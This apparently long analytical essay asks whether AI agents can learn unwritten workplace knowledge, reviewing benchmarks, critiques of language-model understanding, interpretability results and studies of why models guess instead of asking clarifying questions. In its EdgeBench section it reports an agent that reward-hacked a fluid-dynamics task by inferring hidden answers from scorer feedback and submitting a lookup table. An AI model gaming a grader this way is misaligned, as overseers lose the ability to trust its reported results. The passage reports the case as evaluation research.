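One method that might learn from less data is on-policy self-distillation. After a week's work, the developer uses the model with the whole week in its context as a teacher and the same model without that context as a student. The student attempts a task, and for each token it writes, the developer compares two probabilities:

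gap = log p(token | task) − log p(token | task, the week's experience).

Training reduces the average gap. Suppose the student assigns a 50% probability to a command that deletes old customers, while the teacher, given the manager's complaints, assigns it 1%. The gap is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, so training makes the student much less likely to produce the command. The method needs no outside score and gives feedback on every token, not just at the end. But the student can only learn the teacher's interpretation. If the teacher wrongly infers that the company never deletes any customers, training puts that error in the student's weights, where the manager can't find and correct it as she could in a notes file.

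Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, does something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it simulates dozens of games for each step of the real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a simulated manager would reflect only the rules the model had already discovered.

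In his sketch for the end of 2027, an agent works alongside a person for a week and then gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains the week's lessons into the base model. This may work for many tasks, but it brings back the problem of weak signals, because the manager could give a thumbs up on Friday and discover in January that an important customer is missing.

### What EdgeBench measured

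EdgeBench tests whether agents learn during a long job. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours per task, counting only the tasks for which Zhu and colleagues had a record of the time. The agent has at least 12 hours per task. It can run any number of its own tests and submit its work to a separate program, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. Each of five models attempted every task three times.

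Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The fit was very close, with a mean R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula is equivalent to

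dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x).

Zhu and colleagues explain this by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. Progress depends on how much the agent has already achieved, x, and how much remains, 1 − x. They use the logarithm of time because harder achievements take disproportionately more searching. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight, so the second doubling of time added fewer points than the first.

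| Model | Score after 12 hours | Estimated ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 55 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 52 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 63 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.0 | 34 | 91% |

The ceilings are much less certain than the scores. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling, but based on a curve reconstructed from the published scores, it would need about a week of work to match what Opus 4.8 achieved in 12 hours. Several other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, and they may level off at different heights. Zhu and colleagues caution that a ceiling describes what is attainable over the period they fitted, not an absolute limit.

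A rising best score could also come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good one. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous session or as six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between and only the best result kept. It scored 43.0 in the continuous session and 36.1 in the separate attempts, so the agent did use what it had learned earlier in the session. On 42 tasks, a version with a context of a million tokens also outscored one with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Both versions could keep notes and files, so the notes evidently did not preserve everything useful.

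Newer models also learned faster. On 18 tasks where all models made similarly poor first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). This is some of the best evidence for the optimists because it concerns adapting to an unfamiliar task rather than recall from training.

The agents had far more feedback than a workplace provides, however. In one 12-hour run, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions, of which 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. An agent that is scored often can also learn to exploit the scoring instead of solving the task. During the benchmark's development, one agent made more than 400 submissions on a fluid dynamics problem, worked out the hidden answers from the reported errors and got a perfect score with a lookup table. The best solution that used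 physics scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks.

EdgeBench did not test whether agents learn across sessions. Each run started afresh, so an agent that had spent 12 hours on one task carried nothing over to the next. To find out, researchers would have to give an agent a series of jobs in the same company and compare its tenth with a newcomer's first attempt. They would also have to check whether it still followed the invoice rule months later, in a job where nobody mentioned invoices.

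### Asking for what is not written

The obvious reply to Ng's argument is that an agent can ask someone for the unwritten knowledge it lacks. This is a good reply for facts that a colleague can state. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database-query tasks within three attempts when it received all the missing information at the start. The model could therefore use the knowledge once someone had put it into words, even though it could not have worked it out alone.

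Before an agent can ask for missing information, it has to notice the gap, and it often can't tell from the request alone. Elfeki and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw only the task description. A questionnaire at the start of the job would therefore miss most of what matters. All the models did much worse when they had to ask for the information than when they were given it.

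The agent also has to find a person who knows the answer. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench has every answer, but in the sales office the manager may have forgotten why the invoice rule exists, while an accountant remembers. When people can't state what they know as a rule, an agent can do better by showing them cases than by asking for principles. It could list ten customers it proposes to delete and let the manager cross off the ones she wants to keep. That captures some of her judgement, though only for customers who resemble the ten.

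Finally, the agent has to retain the answers. If an office has 40 unwritten rules and each takes five minutes to explain, explaining them all to a newcomer takes about three hours and twenty minutes, and her colleagues only have to do it once. With an agent that forgets, they would have to repeat the explanations whenever the rules came up. Notes largely solve this for rules that fit into a sentence, without any change to the model's weights. Asking questions therefore makes the argument from unwritten knowledge much weaker where someone knows the answer and can state it. It helps less where people recognise a mistake only when they see it. Where the manager has not yet made up her mind, a question can at best prompt her to decide.

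## The case that present architectures cannot understand, and the replies

Some critics think language models lack something essential that neither more training nor better office records can supply. They claim that a language model understands nothing, however well it performs, and that its design will keep it from acting reliably in situations unlike those in its training. A person can accept either claim without the other. A calculator understands nothing and almost never makes a mistake, while a new employee may understand her instructions and still delete the wrong customer records. How much the sales manager can safely delegate depends on reliability, but critics often infer that a model is unreliable from its lack of understanding.

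### The octopus thought experiment

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. They illustrate the argument with a story:

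1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since his replies only need to fit the conversation.
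4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it.
5. A bear attacks A, who has nothing but a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her.

The crucial premise is that meaning connects language to something outside language, and that text alone carries too little information for anyone to learn the connection. If this is right, more text does not help, and the octopus could not pick out a coconut however long it listened. It also could not memorise a reply for every occasion, because people keep saying new things.

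Bender and Koller make the same point with the programming language Java. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on the results of running it, could not execute a program, because nothing in its training connects programs to what they do.

### Replies to the octopus

One reply, made in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), is that if understanding means connecting forms to intents, a system that handles only forms fails by definition. Bender and Koller answer that they chose the most general definition they could, and that any definition without a link to the world leaves out what language is for. They also predict that a system with access only to form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and this prediction does not depend on the definition.

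*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that "understanding" covers several different things. Text is enough to learn how concepts relate, but not to learn physical skills. An agent could learn from text that an unpaid invoice is a debt, that a debt needs a debtor, and that deleting the debtor's record makes the debt harder to collect. Its work for the sales manager does not require physical skills.

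Some evidence also suggests that text contains more about the world than the octopus story allows. Language models and image models represent words and pictures as lists of numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys findings that simple linear transformations can closely align the two kinds of list, even when the models learned separately. Similarly, someone who knew only the distances between all the towns in a country could place every town once she had located a few. Bender and Koller could object that the octopus cannot link even a few words to things in the world, and fitting such a transformation does normally require some matched words and pictures. But if a few links are enough, a model that learned mostly from text might need only a little contact with the world.

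Current agents already have such contact. Developers now train models on the results of running code and on people's judgements of their answers, and many models also process images. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the octopus stands for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system might learn some meaning from this additional data. They also concede that the tests programmers store alongside their Java code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, provide partial grounding. So their argument does not show that today's chatbots lack understanding, and the success of these chatbots does not refute it.

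Bender and Koller also accept that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. The customer database is such a world. An agent that can list its tables and count its rows has direct access to what "customer" refers to in this job, but it lacks access to the manager's intent. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails because he cannot form and test hypotheses about what the speakers intend. Asking a clarifying question is one way to do this, although the answer arrives as more text. If the manager crosses names off a list of proposed deletions, she also identifies particular records that both she and the agent can inspect.

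### LeCun's case for a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, bases his case mainly on reliability. In his view, a system that acts sensibly in unfamiliar situations has to predict the results of each possible action before choosing one. He calls the part that makes these predictions a world model. He told MIT Technology Review that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions", according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports.

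Part of LeCun's argument is about data. A typical language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch. This comparison probably overstates the child's advantage, because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive. LeCun's own design discards much of the detail in video.

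He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An ordinary video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including details that nobody could predict, such as the exact ripples on a pond. A JEPA first uses an encoder f to turn each observation x into a compact list of numbers. A predictor g then estimates the next list from the current one and the action a. Training reduces the error

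‖g(f(x_now), a) − f(x_next)‖.

The encoder could turn every observation into the same list of numbers, which would make prediction trivial and useless. A recent version, LeJEPA, prevents this by also pushing the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that in certain simple worlds this recipe recovers the variables that govern what happens. The proof assumes that the rules of change stay fixed and that each step includes random noise. *DSReg* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only up to a rotation. For example, the model may represent a cup's height and its sideways position as two mixtures of both. A planner can still use these mixtures because rotation preserves distances, but a person cannot read the cup's height directly from them. A sales office fits the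 assumptions poorly because its rules change whenever the finance department rewrites them.

The latest large test of the approach comes from Meta's research group, though LeCun is not an author. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video from 12 kinds of robot. To give the robot a task, they show it a picture of the finished result. The software then uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted end state is closest to the encoded picture.

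On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them correctly in 27%. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 60%, 30% and 21%. The rival model π0.5, which takes instructions in words, did better at picking and placing (53%) but almost never succeeded at grasping (5%) and never at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because its robot training data rarely contained the word "lift". They caution against a direct comparison, because the models differ in training and in how they receive goals.

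The results support LeCun's expectation that such models improve with scale. A curve fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. But the curve is flattening, and Zholus and colleagues think the model is close to the limit of what it can learn from its current data and training.

Planning this way is much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that an earlier JEPA took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels. People cannot read the JEPA's predictions directly, which the survey notes as a drawback. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single model that can either act at once or compare possible actions first, so a robot would not have to plan every movement.

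RoboJEPA's planner needs a picture of the finished job. The sales manager's request includes no equivalent, because she has not said what a clean database looks like. A good world model might predict that deleting a customer will erase the company's record of a debt, but it would not predict whether she minds. It could still help an agent decide when to ask, by showing that two readings of her request lead to very different results.

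LeCun's programme is also at an early stage. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat has since said the company is still researching and building, but he did not disclose product plans or a timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The programme seems unlikely to produce an office agent by the end of 2027.

### Marcus and the code around the model

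Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. His objection is about reliability. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that could often multiply large numbers correctly after extensive training. He wrote that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball but is useless for multiplication, where there is "no partial credit for coming close".

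The same applies to long jobs in which every step matters. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, the figure rises to about 90% (0.999^100). Marcus thinks that such improvements depend on conventional code. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he claimed that AI companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023. He said that they all do it now but none of them wants to admit it, partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money. He regards the result as the hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules that he has long recommended.

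He has a point about the products. The code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around the basic loop of tool calls. But the number of lines is weak evidence of where the ability comes from. A permission menu can take thousands of lines and contain no knowledge of databases. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, explains that the expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in their rules, whereas today the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory.

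Some work has also moved from the harness into the model, such as the search for relevant files in Claude Code. If reliability came only from adding rules, we would expect the opposite. If a model and its harness together do the job well, the sales manager gets a reliable agent even if Marcus is right about why it works. His objection implies a delay only if programmers cannot write the necessary rules. They can easily write a rule for unpaid invoices, but they can hardly write one for customers who might take offence.

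### What researchers have found inside models

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model merely repeats patterns or keeps track of a situation, so researchers have looked inside models. In an early experiment, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, and the researchers never gave the model the rules or showed it a board. They then trained a second, much smaller program, which learned to work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model mostly chose moves that were legal in the new position. The model had evidently built something like a board and was using it to choose moves.

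The Othello result counts against the idea that a model trained to predict text can learn only surface patterns. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, while no list of emails determines what a manager wants.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the human brain happens separately and unconsciously, but that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it. People can report this information, hold it in mind deliberately, reason with it and apply it to different tasks. The researchers looked for internal states in language models that have these properties.

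Their method measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in h affects the final layer at the current position and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then computed

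word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final numbers into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could talk about in general from what it happens to say in one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared in the scores, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. When the model read faulty code, its internal states reflected the bug. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the word lists alone because it shows that the states affect what the model can do.

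Gurnee and colleagues discuss the limits of the comparison with the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, whereas the states they studied pass through the layers in one direction. Their method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the finding shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

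Two of the theory's developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the work, but it is not an independent replication.

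The finding does not settle whether a model understands, because the two sides disagree about what would count as understanding. Someone who thinks understanding means having the right internal states and using them flexibly will see it as substantial evidence. Bender and Koller could reply that the method links internal states to words, whereas meaning is a relation between words and things outside language. We also learn little about reliability from the finding. A model might hold the word "duplicate" in its workspace and reason with it flexibly even when the records in question belong to two different customers who share a name.

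### Whether predicting the next token rules out planning

A common version of the sceptical argument is that a language model only ever predicts the next token, so it cannot plan or decide to ask a question. The premise describes how the model produces its output, but the conclusion does not follow. A chess player also makes one move at a time. Mathematically, the probability of any whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

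p(text) = p(first token) × p(second | first) × p(third | first two) × …

so choosing tokens one by one does not exclude any plan or question. Whether a model looks ahead when it chooses a token is something researchers have to find out by experiment. The workspace study provides some evidence that it does, since it found internal states that influence words the model may produce much later.

Pretraining can also teach a model something about consequences. Many documents show a database command followed by its result, such as the number of records deleted. To predict that number, the model has to predict what the command does. This contradicts a strong reading of LeCun's claim, though it does not show that the predictions are reliable.

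In later training, developers reward whole courses of action. A standard method changes the model's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where R is the score for the entire attempt, b is the average score, and the sum covers every token the model produced. In the earlier example, an agent that asked which copy of the database to use scored 0.95, while one that guessed scored 0.8 on average. If the agent asks half the time, b is 0.875. Every token of the question then receives a positive weight of 0.075, and the tokens of a guess receive −0.075 on average. The agent becomes more likely to ask because of a result that came long after the question. How well this works in practice is a matter for experiment, but nothing in the architecture forbids it.

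An agent can also find out some consequences by trying things. It can run the clean-up on the test copy, count what is missing and start again. LeCun's objection is much stronger where the agent gets only one attempt. The agent cannot learn from a test copy whether a customer will sue after losing his account history, so it has to predict this from what it has learned elsewhere. The dispute is therefore about how well a model's predictions carry over to new situations, which the architecture alone does not determine.

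### Where the three positions make different predictions

The claim that language models cannot, even in principle, understand makes few predictions, because its supporters can count almost any behaviour as performance without understanding. The claim about reliability can be tested against the two more optimistic views.

| What to observe | If more training is enough | If judgement comes later | If the architecture is the obstacle |
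|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has all the relevant facts but meets a new kind of case | Errors fall quickly with each new model | Most errors disappear once it has the facts | Errors persist from one model to the next |
| An agent faces an unfamiliar job with a gap in the request | It notices new kinds of gap | It notices gaps that its surroundings reveal, and misses unwritten customs | It asks the kinds of question it practised and misses others |
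| Developers change the model but keep the harness the same | Reliability rises steadily | It rises mainly on work that programs can check | It levels off unless programmers add rules |
| Systems that plan with a learned world model mature | They have no great advantage | They still lack the office's unwritten knowledge | They overtake language models in unfamiliar situations |

Tests that give the agent all the facts are the most informative, because they separate missing knowledge from poor use of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored high on HiL-Bench when it had all the information, which suggests that missing facts are the main problem. But that test used ordinary database queries, a kind of task that models have practised extensively. Games whose rules a model has to discover, as in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, are a better test of unfamiliar situations, though they are very different from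 office work.

A fairer test for the sales office would use a customer who owes nothing but is suing the company. The agent would have every document about him but no rule that covers him, and researchers would see whether it stops before deleting his record. They could repeat this with many unusual cases and several generations of models in the same harness. If the error rate had barely moved by the end of 2027, despite large gains on routine clean-ups, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If it had fallen along with the routine errors, the sceptics would have to explain why an architecture they say cannot handle new situations was handling more of them.

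## Why models guess when they could ask

An agent that deletes the wrong customers without asking may not have noticed that information was missing, or its training may have rewarded answering more than asking. An agent that is willing to ask but fails to notice missing information will ask in the wrong places, while one that notices it but has learned to answer anyway will rarely ask, though its few questions should be good. Developers can change what they reward fairly quickly, but teaching a model to notice what is missing may take longer.

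### When a question is worth its cost

The rule that a system should ask only if the value of information exceeds the cost of the question is older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to present-day agents, with the value defined as follows:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now.

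Suppose there is a 70% chance that the sales manager's "clean up" means deleting old customers and a 30% chance that it means merging duplicates. The agent is working on the test copy, so a success scores 1 and an error 0. If it acts now, it will delete the old customers, for an expected score of 0.7. If it asks first and her answer makes her meaning clear, it will score 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3, and the agent should ask if the drawbacks come to less than that.

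On the live copy, with no backup, an error might cost 5. The expected result of acting now is then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8,

and the question is worth 1.8, six times as much as before. (If the agent could also leave the database alone and score 0, the question would be worth 1, because doing nothing beats guessing.) In general, if the likelier reading has probability p and an error costs L, the question is worth (1 − p)(1 + L) to an agent that must otherwise act. For a question that costs 0.1, the agent should guess only if it is more than 90% sure on the test copy, but more than 98% sure on the live one.

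The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so it cannot decide when to ask from its uncertainty alone. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimate the usefulness of a question from entropy, a measure of how widely a model's guesses about the user's meaning are spread. This works well when errors are about equally serious everywhere. When their system could ask about only 10% of examples, choosing them by entropy improved results twice as much as choosing them at random. But a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits on either copy of the database. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and tests it against a variant that simply seeks the most information.

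The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the manager is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because she sometimes misreads the question, the value of her answer on the test copy falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If she is right only 70% of the time, her answer is worth nothing, because the agent's own best guess is just as good.

A model can also reach the right answer with a poor policy. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) lowers each model's score for the questions it asks and also measures regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. Accurate models did not always score well. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, usually worked out what the user meant but took too many turns.

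### Scores that make guessing the best policy

The rule identifies the best choice for the manager, but in training an agent learns to do whatever scores highest. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and a question ends the attempt because nobody is there to answer. A guess that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 on average, while a question scores 0. Even a guess with a 10% chance of success would score higher on average than a question.

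The training method described earlier weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. Suppose the model asks a question in 20% of its attempts and scores 0 on those, while its guesses score 0.7 on average. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so each question gets a weight of −0.56, while guesses get +0.14 on average. Training therefore makes the model ask less often, even when asking is sensible.

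The harm grows with the number of gaps. If a job has four independent gaps and the agent guesses each correctly 70% of the time, it gets all four right only 24% of the time (0.7^4). If each question takes 0.05 off a full score of 1, an agent that asked about all four would score 0.8. But under a grader that gives no credit for asking, it would score 0, while guessing would average 0.24, so the agent learns to go ahead with a job that it will get wrong about three times out of four.

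An agent that applies the correct rule to one question at a time can also go wrong when there are several gaps. Settling one of the four gaps raises the chance of success from 24% to 34%. If success earns 1 point and each question deducts 0.15, the agent will conclude that no question is worth asking. But asking all four would guarantee success and deduct 0.60, leaving 0.40 points, compared with an expected 0.24 without asking.

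Many real benchmarks resemble this grader. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, who built HiL-Bench, point out that ordinary coding benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a solution reached by asking. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) found a similar problem in tests of factual knowledge. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, they used a language model to sort 3,824 questions from four common benchmarks, and it classed between 16% and 53% of them as underspecified, depending on the benchmark. These shares are rough, because the model's labels matched the experts' only 77% of the time.

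The question in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is one of the benchmark questions. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong because the answer key gives Manchester City. It would also have been marked wrong for asking which championship the user meant. Huang and colleagues then had a model that could see the answer key rewrite the underspecified questions to make them complete. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, in one case from 34.6% to 51.8%. Because the rewriter knew the answers, these results are an upper limit on what clearer questions could achieve, but they suggest that the models often had the knowledge and only needed to know what the user meant.

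Developers who use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses, even though a benchmark does not train a model by itself.

Experiments confirm that changing the reward changes how readily a model answers. *Abstain-R1*, a 2026 study of models trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, varied the penalty for declining a question the model could have answered. With no penalty, the model was best at both tasks, but it also declined many answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. Adding a penalty restored much of that accuracy. *When and What to Ask* (2026) penalises the opposite error, deducting two points when a model answers too early. These experiments don't prove that commercial models acquired their habits in the same way, since their makers rarely publish the rewards they use.

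### What raters see

Preference training can also discourage questions, even when people do the scoring. Raters typically judge a reply before the conversation continues, so they compare a complete answer with a question that has not yet helped anyone. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that leading models guess instead of asking because this way of judging leads raters to prefer complete answers that assume too much.

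If they are right, even a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the answer over the question 70% of the time. In the scoring formula given earlier for preference training, the answer then leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When developers train the model on these scores, they usually add a penalty of weight β for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The policy that best balances the two multiplies the odds of answering rather than asking by

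e^(0.85/β).

With β = 0.1, a common setting, this is nearly 5,000. A model that used to ask half the time would then ask about once in 5,000 such cases. Actual training may stop well short of this, but the calculation shows how a 70% preference among raters can become something a model does almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues address this by judging a clarifying question only after the user has replied and the model has answered. Suppose ten managers all type "clean up", but seven want deletions and three want duplicates merged. A direct answer satisfies seven. A question that reveals what each manager wants lets the model satisfy all ten, so it is rated above the direct answer. If the question doesn't help, the model still satisfies only seven, and ties go to the direct answer to discourage pointless questions.

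The researchers tested this on short factual questions that human annotators had given several acceptable answers, with a language model playing a user who wanted each answer. They trained three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, to ask a question every time, and measured how well the final answers matched what the simulated users wanted. The models scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 out of 100 when the quality of their questions was judged by later turns in the conversation, and 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when it was judged by a scoring model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

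This supports part of the explanation, since judgements of a single turn were a poor way to tell useful questions from useless ones. But the comparison was only between questions, so it did not measure how often raters prefer an answer over a question, which the speculation about leading models depends on.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering. The better reward led these models to ask 56% to 61% of the time, but they were not good at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when it could do so correctly, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choices.

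### Flagging ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models hold back questions. It uses 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Annotators had labelled 425 of them clear and 575 ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

Su and Cardie told ten models to answer the questions and, separately, asked them to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked the answers for clarifying questions, and counted a reply as asking one even if it also gave an answer. The table gives results for five of the ten models, working without retrieved text.

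| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions wrongly flagged | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

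When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged more than half of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 flagged only 15%. Yet none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its answers. The models asked even less often when given retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the highest rate for ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%. The passages also made GPT-4o less likely to recognise ambiguity, and it flagged 62% of ambiguous questions instead of 80%. Su and Cardie think that models treat the presence of supporting text as a sign that they can answer. This possibility is worrying for an agent that searches files before it acts, because a document about old customers would not show whether the manager wants them deleted.

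The title *Knowing but Not Showing* overstates how well most of these models distinguish unclear questions from clear ones. They also flagged many clear questions, and their average accuracy across the two groups was between 51% and 62%, where random guessing would score 50%. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question, it would have done so for about 72% of the 1,000 questions, and more than a third of those would have been clear. Given these results, a developer might reasonably prefer a model that just answers.

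However, the labels may understate the models' knowledge. Huang and colleagues avoided a closely related version of this collection for most of their work because its annotators disagreed about how much ambiguity was enough to count. The annotators had also searched Wikipedia for every possible reading, including some that few users would have in mind. A wrong answer to a trivia question also does little harm, since a user who meant the other Annie can say so, and answering first may be better under the value-of-information rule. Su and Cardie's instruction to answer the question probably discouraged clarifying questions too.

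All the models named in the main results date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are poor evidence of how often today's chatbots ask clarifying questions. The exact versions are also in some doubt, because an appendix table lists two Claude 4.5 models where the text has Claude 3.5. The study is more useful for showing that a model can treat the same question very differently depending on whether someone asks it to answer or to look for ambiguity.

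### Choosing the right question from a list

Reluctance to ask should matter much less when the task is to choose a question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems with one missing fact and a list of facts they could ask for. In the logic set, each problem gives rules and facts about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The model has to choose the one further fact that would settle whether she is, say, pleasant. In the planning set, the model sees a partial description of some stacked blocks and has to choose the fact that would determine the shortest way to rearrange them, or reply that it needs no further fact.

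OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score on logic, 49.9%, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 had the best score on planning, 47.3%. On school mathematics problems with a missing number, the best models scored above 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that these were easier because they involve fewer facts and shorter chains of reasoning. By comparison, a conventional search program that worked through up to ten steps solved 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

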